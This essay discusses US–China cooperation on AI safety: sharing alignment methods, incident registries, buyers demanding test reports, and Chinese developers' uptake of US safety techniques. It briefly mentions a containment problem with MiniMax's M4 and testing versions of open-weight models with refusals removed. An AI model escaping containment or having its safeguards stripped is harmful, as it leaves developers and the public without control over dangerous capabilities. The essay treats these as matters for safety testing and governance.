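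Sharing safety technology with a rival has a Cold War precedent. In the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for permissive action links, which prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, with the Soviet Union. American officials could explain the early versions without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons, and they benefited if no Soviet officer could fire one without permission. An alignment method would likewise be worth sharing if its developers could explain it without revealing anything sensitive about their models and would benefit from a rival using it.

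Incident data could be the easiest place to start, if the two sides at first share only categories and dates. In October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries called for an international body to set containment standards for models capable of cyberattacks, keep a registry of serious incidents, and eventually make the registry public. As of early December, no government had announced such a body. Containment is a problem in both countries, as MiniMax found with M4, but the standards would apply only while a developer held the only copies of a model.

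Chinese and US scientists have long cooperated on AI safety. Bucknall and colleagues found that in 2017 China overtook Britain as the most common foreign partner on US researchers' AI safety papers, though most such papers have no foreign co-authors. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* offers an agenda for joint work, including secure systems for running tests and ways to assess loss of control.

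Companies find cooperation harder, even within one country. Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in 2025, but *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in 2026 they only "nearly agreed" to stress-test each other's public models. A similar exchange between Anthropic and DeepSeek seems unlikely while Anthropic accuses DeepSeek of distilling Claude.

### Could buyers insist on tests?

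The IDAIS scientists suggested in Venice that governments make access to their markets depend on meeting global safety standards, according to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. Private companies could set similar conditions without waiting for a treaty. If a large model had no test report, a sharing site could refuse to list it, a cloud company to host it, and a bank to use it.

At least one cloud company already tests Chinese models itself. When Microsoft added DeepSeek R1 to its catalogue in January 2025, it said it had probed the model for weaknesses and reviewed its security. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, later told US senators that the company had altered the model to remove harmful effects, but these measures protected only Microsoft's own customers.

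Buyers would have to make demands before a model is published to affect its release, but many have little to bargain with because they can download open weights for free and have no payments to withhold. Large hosts have more leverage with Moonshot because they need its agreement to sell access to Kimi and could ask for test results in the same negotiation. DeepSeek requires no such agreement, so a host can only threaten not to carry the model.

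Even a small group of paying customers might be able to influence a developer. Moonshot's reported valuation implies revenue of about $300 million a year, so buyers who account for 5% of that could threaten to withdraw $15 million a year. By comparison, ten attempts at UK AISI's simulated company network cost about $460 with GLM-5.2 at advertised prices. Building good tests and delaying a launch cost far more, but institutes have already built many of the tests, and Moonshot publishes its weights some days after launch.

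Buyers would need a common standard, or a developer could send each of them whichever results looked best. The tests would also have to cover a version of the model with its refusals removed. A company choosing a customer service model has little reason to ask for that, because the danger falls on other people. Insurers and governments have more reason to. A government gives Chinese developers a reason to test if it buys any model with good enough results, but not if it bans its agencies from using Chinese models.

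A requirement set by a model-sharing site could affect more people, but a developer could upload the weights elsewhere, such as Alibaba's ModelScope. If American sites required something that Chinese sites didn't, downloads would probably move to the Chinese sites. The requirement would work better if the big sites in both countries adopted it together.

### Have Chinese companies adopted US safety methods?

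Chinese developers have adopted some of the safety methods that US labs have published. DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report on its V3 model says the company used constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022 in which a model judges answers against written principles. Anthropic developed the method to make models harmless, but DeepSeek used it mainly to improve answers to open-ended questions, where no program can check whether an answer is right.

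In its safety evaluation of R1 in *Nature*, DeepSeek also used public test sets from US researchers, including one based on Anthropic's attempts to provoke harmful answers.

The evidence on data filtering is weaker. Moonshot filtered K3.1 Pro's training data a year after OpenAI did the same for gpt-oss. Moonshot may have learned from published research, but the draft export controls gave it a separate reason to filter the data.

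DeepSeek's December policy is also uncertain evidence, because European law may have influenced it as much as American example did, and because it shows only what the company intends to do.

The most important safety practice for open-weight models is to fine-tune a model to be as dangerous as possible and then test it. Chinese companies have been slower to adopt this practice. OpenAI published its method for gpt-oss, but no Chinese developer had reported such a test when Casper and colleagues reviewed the field. Chinese developers seem to adopt safety methods more quickly when the methods also improve the product than when a bad result could only delay a release. The documentation for DeepSeek's planned V4.1-Pro should show whether DeepSeek has begun to run such tests.
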